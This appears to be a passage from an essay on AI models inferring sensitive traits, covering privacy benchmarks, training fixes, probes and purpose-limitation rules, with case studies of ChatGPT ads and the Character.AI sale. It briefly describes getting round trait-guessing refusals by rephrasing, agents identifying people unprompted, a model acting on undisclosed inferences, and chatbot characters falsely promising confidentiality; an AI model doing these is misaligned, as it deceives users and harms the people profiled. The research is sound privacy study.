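| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

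All of these agents completed at least 95% of the tasks, so being good at the work did not stop them from leaking information. The leak rates overstate how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak and worded instructions to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing. Comparisons between models are more informative, as are comparisons of one model running in different agent software. Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher under OpenClaw than under Claude Code.

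The most worrying result for inference is that agents leaked ordinary details, from which others can work out sensitive things, more often than information that looks sensitive. They leaked credit card details in 17% of cases and American social security numbers in 29%, but booking details in 77% and personal preferences in 85%. If Omar's assistant mentions to his employer that he always books hotels near a dialysis clinic, the employer learns more about his health than it would from his card number.

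#### Prompts and training

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that this made models share everything or nothing. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) report that newer models respond better. Their test counts both leaks and omissions, meaning responses that leave out something the task needed. With a privacy instruction, GPT-5.5's leaks fell from 23% to 15% of responses, Claude Opus 4.7's from 34% to 23%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 41% to 30%. Claude's omissions rose from 11% to 17%, while the other two models' fell slightly. The share of responses with neither fault rose for all three, but reached only 71% for GPT-5.5, the best of them. Here too, the test used scenarios in which models had already leaked information.

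A more ambitious approach is to have the model reason about each piece of information before disclosing it. Lan's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, does this with a prompt that asks the model to consider whether each detail is appropriate to share in the context. It also uses reinforcement learning on about 700 generated examples, rewarding the model for including permitted details and leaving out forbidden ones. Lan reports that the training substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure without making the models less useful, and that the improvement carried over to the PrivacyLens benchmark.

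The reward checks for particular strings, so it can't penalise a hint. A model that must not write "kidney disease" would lose no reward for writing that Omar needs three free mornings a week near the renal unit. Tamber and colleagues replace the string search with human judgment. They collected 3,516 assessments from 599 people, who marked whether each response leaked something or left something out and explained why. During training, a second model uses the assessments for a scenario to compare new responses.

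They retrained small open models with both methods. With Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, an NVIDIA model, the leak rate fell from 56% to 38% under Lan's method and to 29% under their own, which is based on human assessments. Lan's method also raised the omission rate from 53% to 62%, so part of its gain came from saying less, while the omission rate under their method stayed at about 51%. Only a third of the better model's responses neither leaked nor omitted information. It is also unclear what a perfect score would mean, because two people judging whether the same response leaked agreed only 78% of the time.

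Other studies have found the same trade-off between discretion and usefulness. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), safety training reduced leakage by Microsoft's small model Phi-4 on the PrivacyLens benchmark from 38% to 32%, but leakage among its helpful responses fell only from 42% to 41%. The same training made a Qwen model both more discreet and more helpful, so the trade-off is not inevitable. *Loose Lips* (2026) tested seven models in conversations with other agents and found that none of them shared most of what a task required while leaking little.

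*Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how seemingly harmless further training, such as making a model more helpful, can weaken its sense of what to keep private. Such a model might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that adapts a discreet model to its own business would therefore have to test it again.

### Refusing to guess

Developers can also intervene at the last stage, when the model answers. They can train it to refuse when somebody asks it to guess a person's religion or health, and have done so in some settings. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, the safety document published with the model, describes training it not to guess such things as a speaker's intelligence or religious beliefs from their voice, though it could still give a hedged answer about an accent. The share of requests that it handled correctly rose from 60% to 84%.

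Written text seems to get much less protection. Yan and colleagues write that requests to guess someone's traits look harmless, so they don't trigger the refusals that developers train into models. High scores in tests of attribute inference support this claim. Current models also answer requests of this kind. In the test described earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right writer for more than half of the unpublished peer reviews.

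A refusal also doesn't guarantee that the guess stays hidden. Yan and colleagues found that models that follow instructions closely, such as Qwen2.5, sometimes refused at first and then gave the answer anyway. To protect text from these models, the researchers looked for characters they could add to it to steer the model to a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. Combined with TRACE, this reduced Qwen2.5's accuracy from 58% to about 5%. A wrong answer can also harm people if an employer or insurer believes it.

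Refusals would be most useful against a curious manager who pastes in the team's emails and asks who is depressed. But a psychiatrist may have a good reason to look for signs of depression in a patient's diary, and the model usually can't verify who is asking. The manager could also get around a refusal by asking for a summary of how each person is coping. Refusals also depend on a request, and some of the agents that Ko and colleagues studied identified people without being asked.

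### Inferences that a model keeps to itself

None of the disclosure tests detect whether a model acts on an inference it does not disclose. If Alice's assistant infers that she is chronically ill and leaves this out of every email, it gets a perfect score, even if it has used the inference to steer her away from senior jobs for months.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, come closest to testing inference itself. They wrote 288 cases in which a sensitive fact follows from several past conversations but from none of them alone. In one example, a user notes the date of an appointment, mentions a booking code in another conversation, and later comes across a directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a particular clinic. The user then asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list, and the test checks whether the assistant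 mentions the counselling.

Researchers tested six systems for storing an assistant's memories, using the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write the answers. The model stated the complete fact in 6 to 14% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 23% when it could read all the past conversations in full. A case counted if the model stated the fact in at least two of three attempts. Removing the details that linked the conversations, such as a shared code, could change whether the model stated the fact, even though the service, place and date remained. A filter that searches for sensitive words would therefore miss these linking details, which matter most.

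The remaining cases are harder to explain. A memory system called A-Mem gave the model the service, place and date every time, but the model stated the full fact in only 14% of its answers. Yang and colleagues interpret such cases as the model receiving the information without combining it. That may be right, especially for a small model, but the model could also have made the connection without stating it, and its answers would look the same either way.

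Some tests measure how models use information rather than what they disclose. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, check whether a model applies a user's stored preferences in messages where they don't belong. A taste for jokes, for example, should not affect a letter to a court. *PersistBench* (2026) tests, among other things, whether stored memories make a model agree with its user too readily. To detect effects that are less visible in the text, a tester could ask an assistant for career advice many times, with and without the clues to Alice's illness in its history, and compare the answers. A consistent difference would show that the clues influenced the advice, but not whether the model had concluded that she was ill or had only reacted to the word "tired".

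#### Reading the model's internals

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from the numbers inside a model while it processes text. In a 2024 study, Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to read users' traits from a chat model. When they changed the internal numbers, for instance to make the user look wealthier to the model, the chatbot's answers changed to match. Developers could use the same method to look for inferences that a model makes but doesn't state.

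A high probe score alone is weak evidence that a model has inferred anything. It shows that the model's internal numbers contain the information, but Alice's messages also contain the information about her illness, and messages don't make inferences. The word-counting program scored about as well as these probes using only the text.

Researchers could strengthen the evidence in two steps. First, they could show that the probe clearly outperforms any program that sees only the text, ideally on conversations where the trait follows from combining several remarks and not from the writer's style. Then they could suppress the trait inside the model during Alice's conversation and see whether the advice changes. If it did, it would be reasonable to say that the model had inferred the trait and was using it. This still would not be proof, because traits overlap inside a model. Suppressing "chronically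 ill" might also suppress "works night shifts", and the advice could change for that reason.

The reasoning that many models write before they answer is easier to read. If it mentions that Alice seems to have a chronic condition, the model has drawn the inference, even if the final answer leaves it out. Leaving the condition out of the reasoning is only weak evidence that the model didn't infer it, since a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

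Probes also need access to a model's internals, so for most commercial models only the developer can run them, and a regulator would depend on the developer's cooperation. Each probe looks for one trait, so probes, like a ban on named inferences, miss any trait that nobody thought to include. A probe is also an inference tool itself. A provider that ran an illness probe on every conversation, to check that its assistant was not guessing at people's health, would end up with a list of users who are probably ill. It would be better to run the check on invented users or volunteers.

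## Which inferences would a purpose rule permit?

Lawmakers who wanted to extend purpose limitation to inferences could write a rule for any of the four stages. In each version, the test would be whether the inference serves the purpose for which the person shared the information behind it. If it doesn't, an organisation must not:

- draw it (the drawing rule)
- store it (the storage rule)
- use it (the use rule)
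- pass it on (the disclosure rule)

These rules are stricter than the GDPR in two ways. The purpose comes from the person, whereas under the GDPR the controller states it. An inference must also help with that purpose, while the GDPR's five-factor compatibility test would allow some uses that are closely related to the purpose but don't help with it.

### Guessing the right tone

When Alice asks for a formal email to Dan that leaves out her illness, the assistant infers that she wants tact and that Dan may pry. All four rules permit these inferences because they help the assistant write the email she asked for, the assistant need not keep them, and Dan receives three polite sentences without the reasoning behind them.

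If an assistant couldn't make such guesses, Alice would have to describe her history with Dan and disclose things that a good guess lets her leave out. But while working out the tone, the model may also conclude that her illness is chronic. A rule on which inferences a model may draw would have to allow one conclusion and forbid the other within a single computation, and nobody can yet reliably detect an inference that doesn't appear in a model's output.

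The rules lead to different results when the assistant saves a note that Alice is wary of her manager. The note might improve her next email to Dan, but the storage rule forbids saving it because she shared the information to get the current email written.

### Protecting children and people in crisis

OpenAI does not show ads to ChatGPT accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company predicts age from the age a user states, how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the general topics they discuss. People discuss homework to get help with it, so the drawing, storage and use rules all forbid the prediction. The disclosure rule permits it as long as the estimate stays inside the company.

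Many people would dislike that result, because children lie about their age and checking everyone's identity documents instead would collect far more sensitive data. But to find the children, the company also has to estimate every adult's age, and it will get some wrong.

Signs of suicidal intent are harder to judge. If someone tells an assistant that they can't go on, recognising the danger is part of answering them, and the drawing and use rules permit it. But suppose someone asks for help with a will and with finding a new home for their dog, and mentions that they haven't slept for weeks. Because they asked for help with practical matters, a strict reading of the drawing rule forbids the assistant from connecting these facts, although this person may badly need somebody to connect them.

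OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would try to contact the parents of users under 18 who were having suicidal thoughts, and the authorities if harm was imminent. Such an alert can save a life, but it can also break the trust of a teenager who confided in a chatbot because they couldn't talk to their parents. Others who expect an alert may hide how they feel. The disclosure rule forbids the alert unless lawmakers add an exception for emergencies.

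A lasting record of an inference is harder to defend under a purpose rule. Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, gave risk scores to users it had flagged, presumably for safety reasons. When the company went bankrupt, it offered those scores for sale along with other data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

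### Checking a system for bias

A bank can't tell whether its software unfairly rejects one ethnic group unless it knows, or can estimate, its applicants' ethnicity. American lenders generally may not ask car loan applicants for their ethnicity, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, has estimated it from surnames and neighbourhoods to look for discrimination.

Applicants gave their names and addresses to get a loan, so the drawing and use rules forbid using this information to estimate their ethnicity for a fairness check. One could reply that the check serves applicants, who also want a fair decision. But if a person's purpose includes everything they would reasonably welcome, the rule forbids much less, and some applicants would not welcome a bank that labels them by ethnicity. The estimates are also wrong for many people, such as those who took a spouse's surname.

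A bank can avoid labelling anyone by testing the software on invented applicants who differ only in their names. This shows whether names affect the software's decisions, but not whether it rejects more real members of a group because of where they live, which is often the more important question.

EU lawmakers allowed the inference but restricted what developers could do with it. In its original 2024 form, Article 10(5) of the AI Act let developers of high-risk systems process special category data to find and correct bias, if this was strictly necessary and no other data would do. Developers had to keep the data from other parties and delete them after correcting the bias. The storage and disclosure rules would permit a check on much the same terms, if the bank deleted the estimates promptly and published only totals.

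### Advertising in chat assistants

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in the United States. It chooses the ads partly from the context and intent of the current conversation, and uses a language model to interpret that intent across several turns, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. Personalised ads can also draw on past chats and memory. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that OpenAI would ask users to opt in to these. In the EU, where personalised ads were not available at first, OpenAI's policy relies on consent for them and on legitimate interests for ads based on the current chat, location, time of day and device, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*.

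Someone who asks which mattress suits a bad back wants advice about mattresses. Inferring that they are ready to buy one serves the seller, so the drawing and use rules forbid it. OpenAI stresses that its ads run on separate systems from the chat model and don't influence its answers. The separation may well protect the answers, but it also means a second system analyses the conversation only to choose an ad, which makes the breach of the drawing rule clearer.

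The storage rule forbids the list of topics that OpenAI keeps to make personalised ads more relevant. It permits ads based on the current chat if the company keeps no record of what it inferred.

The disclosure rule permits both kinds, because advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks. But an advertiser can supply hints about the conversations it wants to reach. If a removals firm asks for chats about moving house, it can guess that anyone who clicks through to its website is moving, even though OpenAI never sent it a chat. Cox (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* that advertisers can also target people by phone number and email address. This could make it easier to link such a guess to a name.

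OpenAI argues that advertising pays for free access, and its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week. Anthropic, a competitor that earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, argues against ads in *Claude is a space to think*. It says people tell an assistant more than they would type into a search engine. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for a sale. Anthropic adds that advertising incentives tend to expand once introduced, and OpenAI does expect to widen the range of ads it allows.

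OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) rule out ads in conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, and in conversations that reveal grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship. To hold back an ad, OpenAI's systems first have to judge whether somebody is ill, lonely or in financial trouble. A strict drawing rule would forbid this check along with the ads. The check can also miss some cases, because a passing reference does not necessarily rule out an ad. For example, Omar's request for low-potassium recipes might still bring up an ad from a grocer.

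### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In November it chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before, as the opening bidder for its platform, at $10 million. Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reported that the judge made Character.AI name the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors.

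On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale, which covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. They complained that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell it.

The company answered some of this on 2 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reported that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and that the sale would exclude under-18s' accounts and data. The court plans to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

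Character.AI argues that the buyer will run the same service, and that user data are being transferred so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. If that is true, the transfer serves the purpose for which people chatted, and the disclosure rule permits it. If the transfer were blocked, users might lose their histories and creditors might lose money.

But the contract did not hold the buyer to that purpose. In the version signed on 16 November, Character.AI's privacy assurances expired when the sale closed, and the buyer committed to no privacy or safety rules afterwards (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). An earlier draft had left out all nine conditions that the states wanted (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

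The disclosure rule would therefore permit the sale only if the court bound the buyer to the original purpose. The 2025 sale of the genetic testing company 23andMe is a partial precedent. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved it over the objections of several states, and the buyer was a non-profit that had promised to keep the company's privacy policies.

Even with such an order, a rule about inferences covers the risk scores in the sale but not the chats, which are not inferences. If Character.AI deleted the scores, the buyer could have a language model score every user again from the chats. Preventing that would require either ordinary purpose limitation for the chats or a use rule that binds the buyer.

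The sale also includes the company's AI models. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company was "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its model, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models. None of the four rules deals with this, though Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's purpose limit for models would.

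A company can exclude minors from the sale only if it knows who they are. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult stays in the sale unless the company has worked out their real age. Age prediction could therefore protect them, but three of the rules forbid it.

### Where the rules agree

| Case | Drawing rule | Storage rule | Use rule | Disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of Alice's email | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
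| Age prediction | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Permits within the company |
| Signs of suicidal intent | Permits if the person asks for help | Forbids a lasting score | Permits if the person asks for help | Forbids an alert to others |
| Ethnicity estimates for a bias check | Forbids | Permits if soon deleted | Forbids | Permits if only totals leave |
| Advertising based on chats | Forbids | Permits for the current chat only | Forbids | Permits |
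| Sale of Character.AI's risk scores | Does not apply | Forbids keeping the scores at all | Applies once the buyer uses them | Permits if the buyer keeps to the purpose |

Alice's email is the only case on which all four rules agree. In the next four cases, the drawing rule and the use rule give the same result. This counts against the drawing rule, because a regulator can investigate how a company uses an inference much more easily than whether a model has drawn one. The drawing rule would still add something if it covered only deliberate searches, such as running a program over everyone's chats to find people who are ill. A regulator could check for these searches in the company's records of the programs it runs, and Rumbold and Wilson would call such a search wrong even if the company threw the results away.

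The storage rule would have helped Character.AI's users most, because the company would have had no risk scores to sell. The disclosure rule is the weakest, since it lets a company do almost anything internally. It would suit people who trust the service but worry about outsiders.

### Purposes that allow anything

Critics of purpose limitation often object that a company can word its purposes broadly enough to cover whatever it likes. Character.AI's privacy policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Privacy Policy*, lets the company disclose certain information in connection with a merger or a "sale of company assets". According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company argues that the policy already permits the transfer. Yet the same policy assured users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

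The chatbots' assurances about privacy made matters worse. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, describes a filing by the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies. The office called the policy "ambiguous" and quoted the reply users got when they asked whether anyone would share their conversations: "Not without your explicit permission." Jones adds that consumer groups testing a character that posed as a therapist were promised that everything would stay "just between you and me".

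American bankruptcy law has a kind of purpose rule for this situation. If a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in breach of its own privacy policy, the court must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the judge. According to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), the judge in the Character.AI case at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, and later ordered one. But a vague policy is hard to breach, so this requirement gives companies a reason to write vague policies.

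Using the person's purpose instead of the company's removes that reward, since a company can't widen someone else's purpose by rewriting its own policy. People confided in the therapist character after a promise of confidentiality, and any honest account of their purpose would include that promise. The approach is weaker when people's purposes are vague. According to the US Trustee's filing, Character.AI's customers typically spend two hours a day on the platform. Many of them presumably want company or entertainment, and almost any inference that makes a character more engaging would serve those purposes.

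A regulator could also ask the company which inferences its purpose excludes. If the company can't name any, the purpose is too vague to satisfy the rule. OpenAI's list of conversations where it won't place ads suggests that even the provider of a general-purpose assistant can write such exclusions. The regulator would have to hold a company to the exclusions that applied when the person shared the information.

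### Users who want personalisation

Many users like an assistant that remembers them. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were mostly comfortable when the platform used inferences to improve its answers, and a rule that made the assistant forget everything would frustrate them. The rules can permit memory because they take their purposes from people, who can have more than one. If Alice switches on a memory feature, she shares later messages partly so that the assistant will remember them, so the storage rule permits a note that she prefers formal emails.

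It is less clear how much a single switch permits. If a ChatGPT user has turned on both memory and personalised ads, OpenAI may use memories when it selects an ad, though the user may have wanted memory only for better answers. OpenAI rightly offers a separate control that keeps past chats and memory out of advertising, and it lets users see the topics it uses to choose their ads.

Free users can also refuse ads altogether, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. Some accept ads only to save money, so their acceptance is poor evidence that they want a company to draw commercial conclusions from their conversations.

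People's wish for personalisation is therefore a reason to let each person add purposes one at a time, but not to treat everything a provider might learn about them as welcome. Alice may want an assistant that remembers her shift pattern and still object to a note about her health.

### Facts that are dangerous to ignore

Suppose Omar does have kidney disease and asks his assistant how to cut down on salt. A common tip is to use a salt substitute, but many contain potassium chloride, which can be dangerous for people with failing kidneys. If the assistant had to ignore what it could infer from his earlier questions, it might recommend one of these, and he could end up in hospital.

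The drawing and use rules don't require this, because Omar wants to eat more healthily and a warning serves that purpose. The problem is the storage rule, since the clue came from a recipe request weeks ago. In this case the assistant can protect Omar without inferring anything about him, by warning everyone who asks about salt substitutes that people with kidney disease should check with a doctor first.

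General warnings work when the danger comes from a product, but they work badly when it comes from the person's state of mind. If an assistant added a crisis line to every question about wills, people would soon stop noticing it, and the person giving away their dog might miss it too.

Lawmakers would therefore need an exception for serious danger to life. The GDPR has one for a person's "vital interests", but for health data it applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and a distressed adult typing a message usually can consent. A broader exception could let an assistant draw the inference and act on it within the conversation. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that Character.AI this year outlined measures to help users who express thoughts of self-harm find support. An assistant can offer such help without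 keeping a permanent score. A company that wanted to keep one would have to explain why the person's safety requires it.

### People who never used the system

All four rules refer to the purpose for which the person shared the information, but Dan never shared anything with Alice's assistant. Alice described him, the assistant inferred, perhaps unfairly, that he is intrusive, and he doesn't know the conversation took place.

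The simplest rule would permit any inference that serves the user's purpose. Otherwise nobody could get advice about a difficult boss or an ageing parent, and people have always discussed each other with friends. But this rule fails when the user is a threat to the person being discussed. If a man pastes in messages from his former partner and asks where she lives now, the rule would let the model infer the answer because doing so serves his purpose.

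But the woman had her own purpose in writing the messages, perhaps to arrange when he would see the children, and finding her address has nothing to do with that. When a user supplies a third party's own words, the rules could go by the writer's purpose. They would then also stop a manager from using a model to work out from the team's emails who is depressed. A user who pastes in a threatening letter and asks whether the writer is dangerous would need the exception for danger to life.

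When the user supplies only a description, as Alice does, the only purpose on record is hers. That purpose can justify using the guess about Dan to word an email to him, but not building a profile of him. The provider is better placed to build one than any single user. If eight nurses on the ward each complained about Dan to the same assistant, the provider could combine the complaints into a confident assessment of him, even though he has never opened an account and none of the nurses shared anything for that purpose. A ban on linking what different users write about the same person would be fairly easy to check, because it concerns how a company organises its databases.

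Dan can't enforce any of this himself. The GDPR generally requires a controller that obtains data about someone from another person to inform that person's subject, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort. Telling Dan would also reveal what Alice wrote. In practice the company would state the purpose on his behalf, so a legislator or regulator would have to fix the limits in advance.

Companies already make some of these decisions. OpenAI's ban on ads in conversations about illness covers relatives and close friends as well as users. Character.AI's exclusion of minors depends on who held the account. If a mother told a character about her ten-year-old's eating disorder, her chats would still go to the buyer with her account. To protect the child, the exclusion would have to cover chats about minors as well as chats by them.
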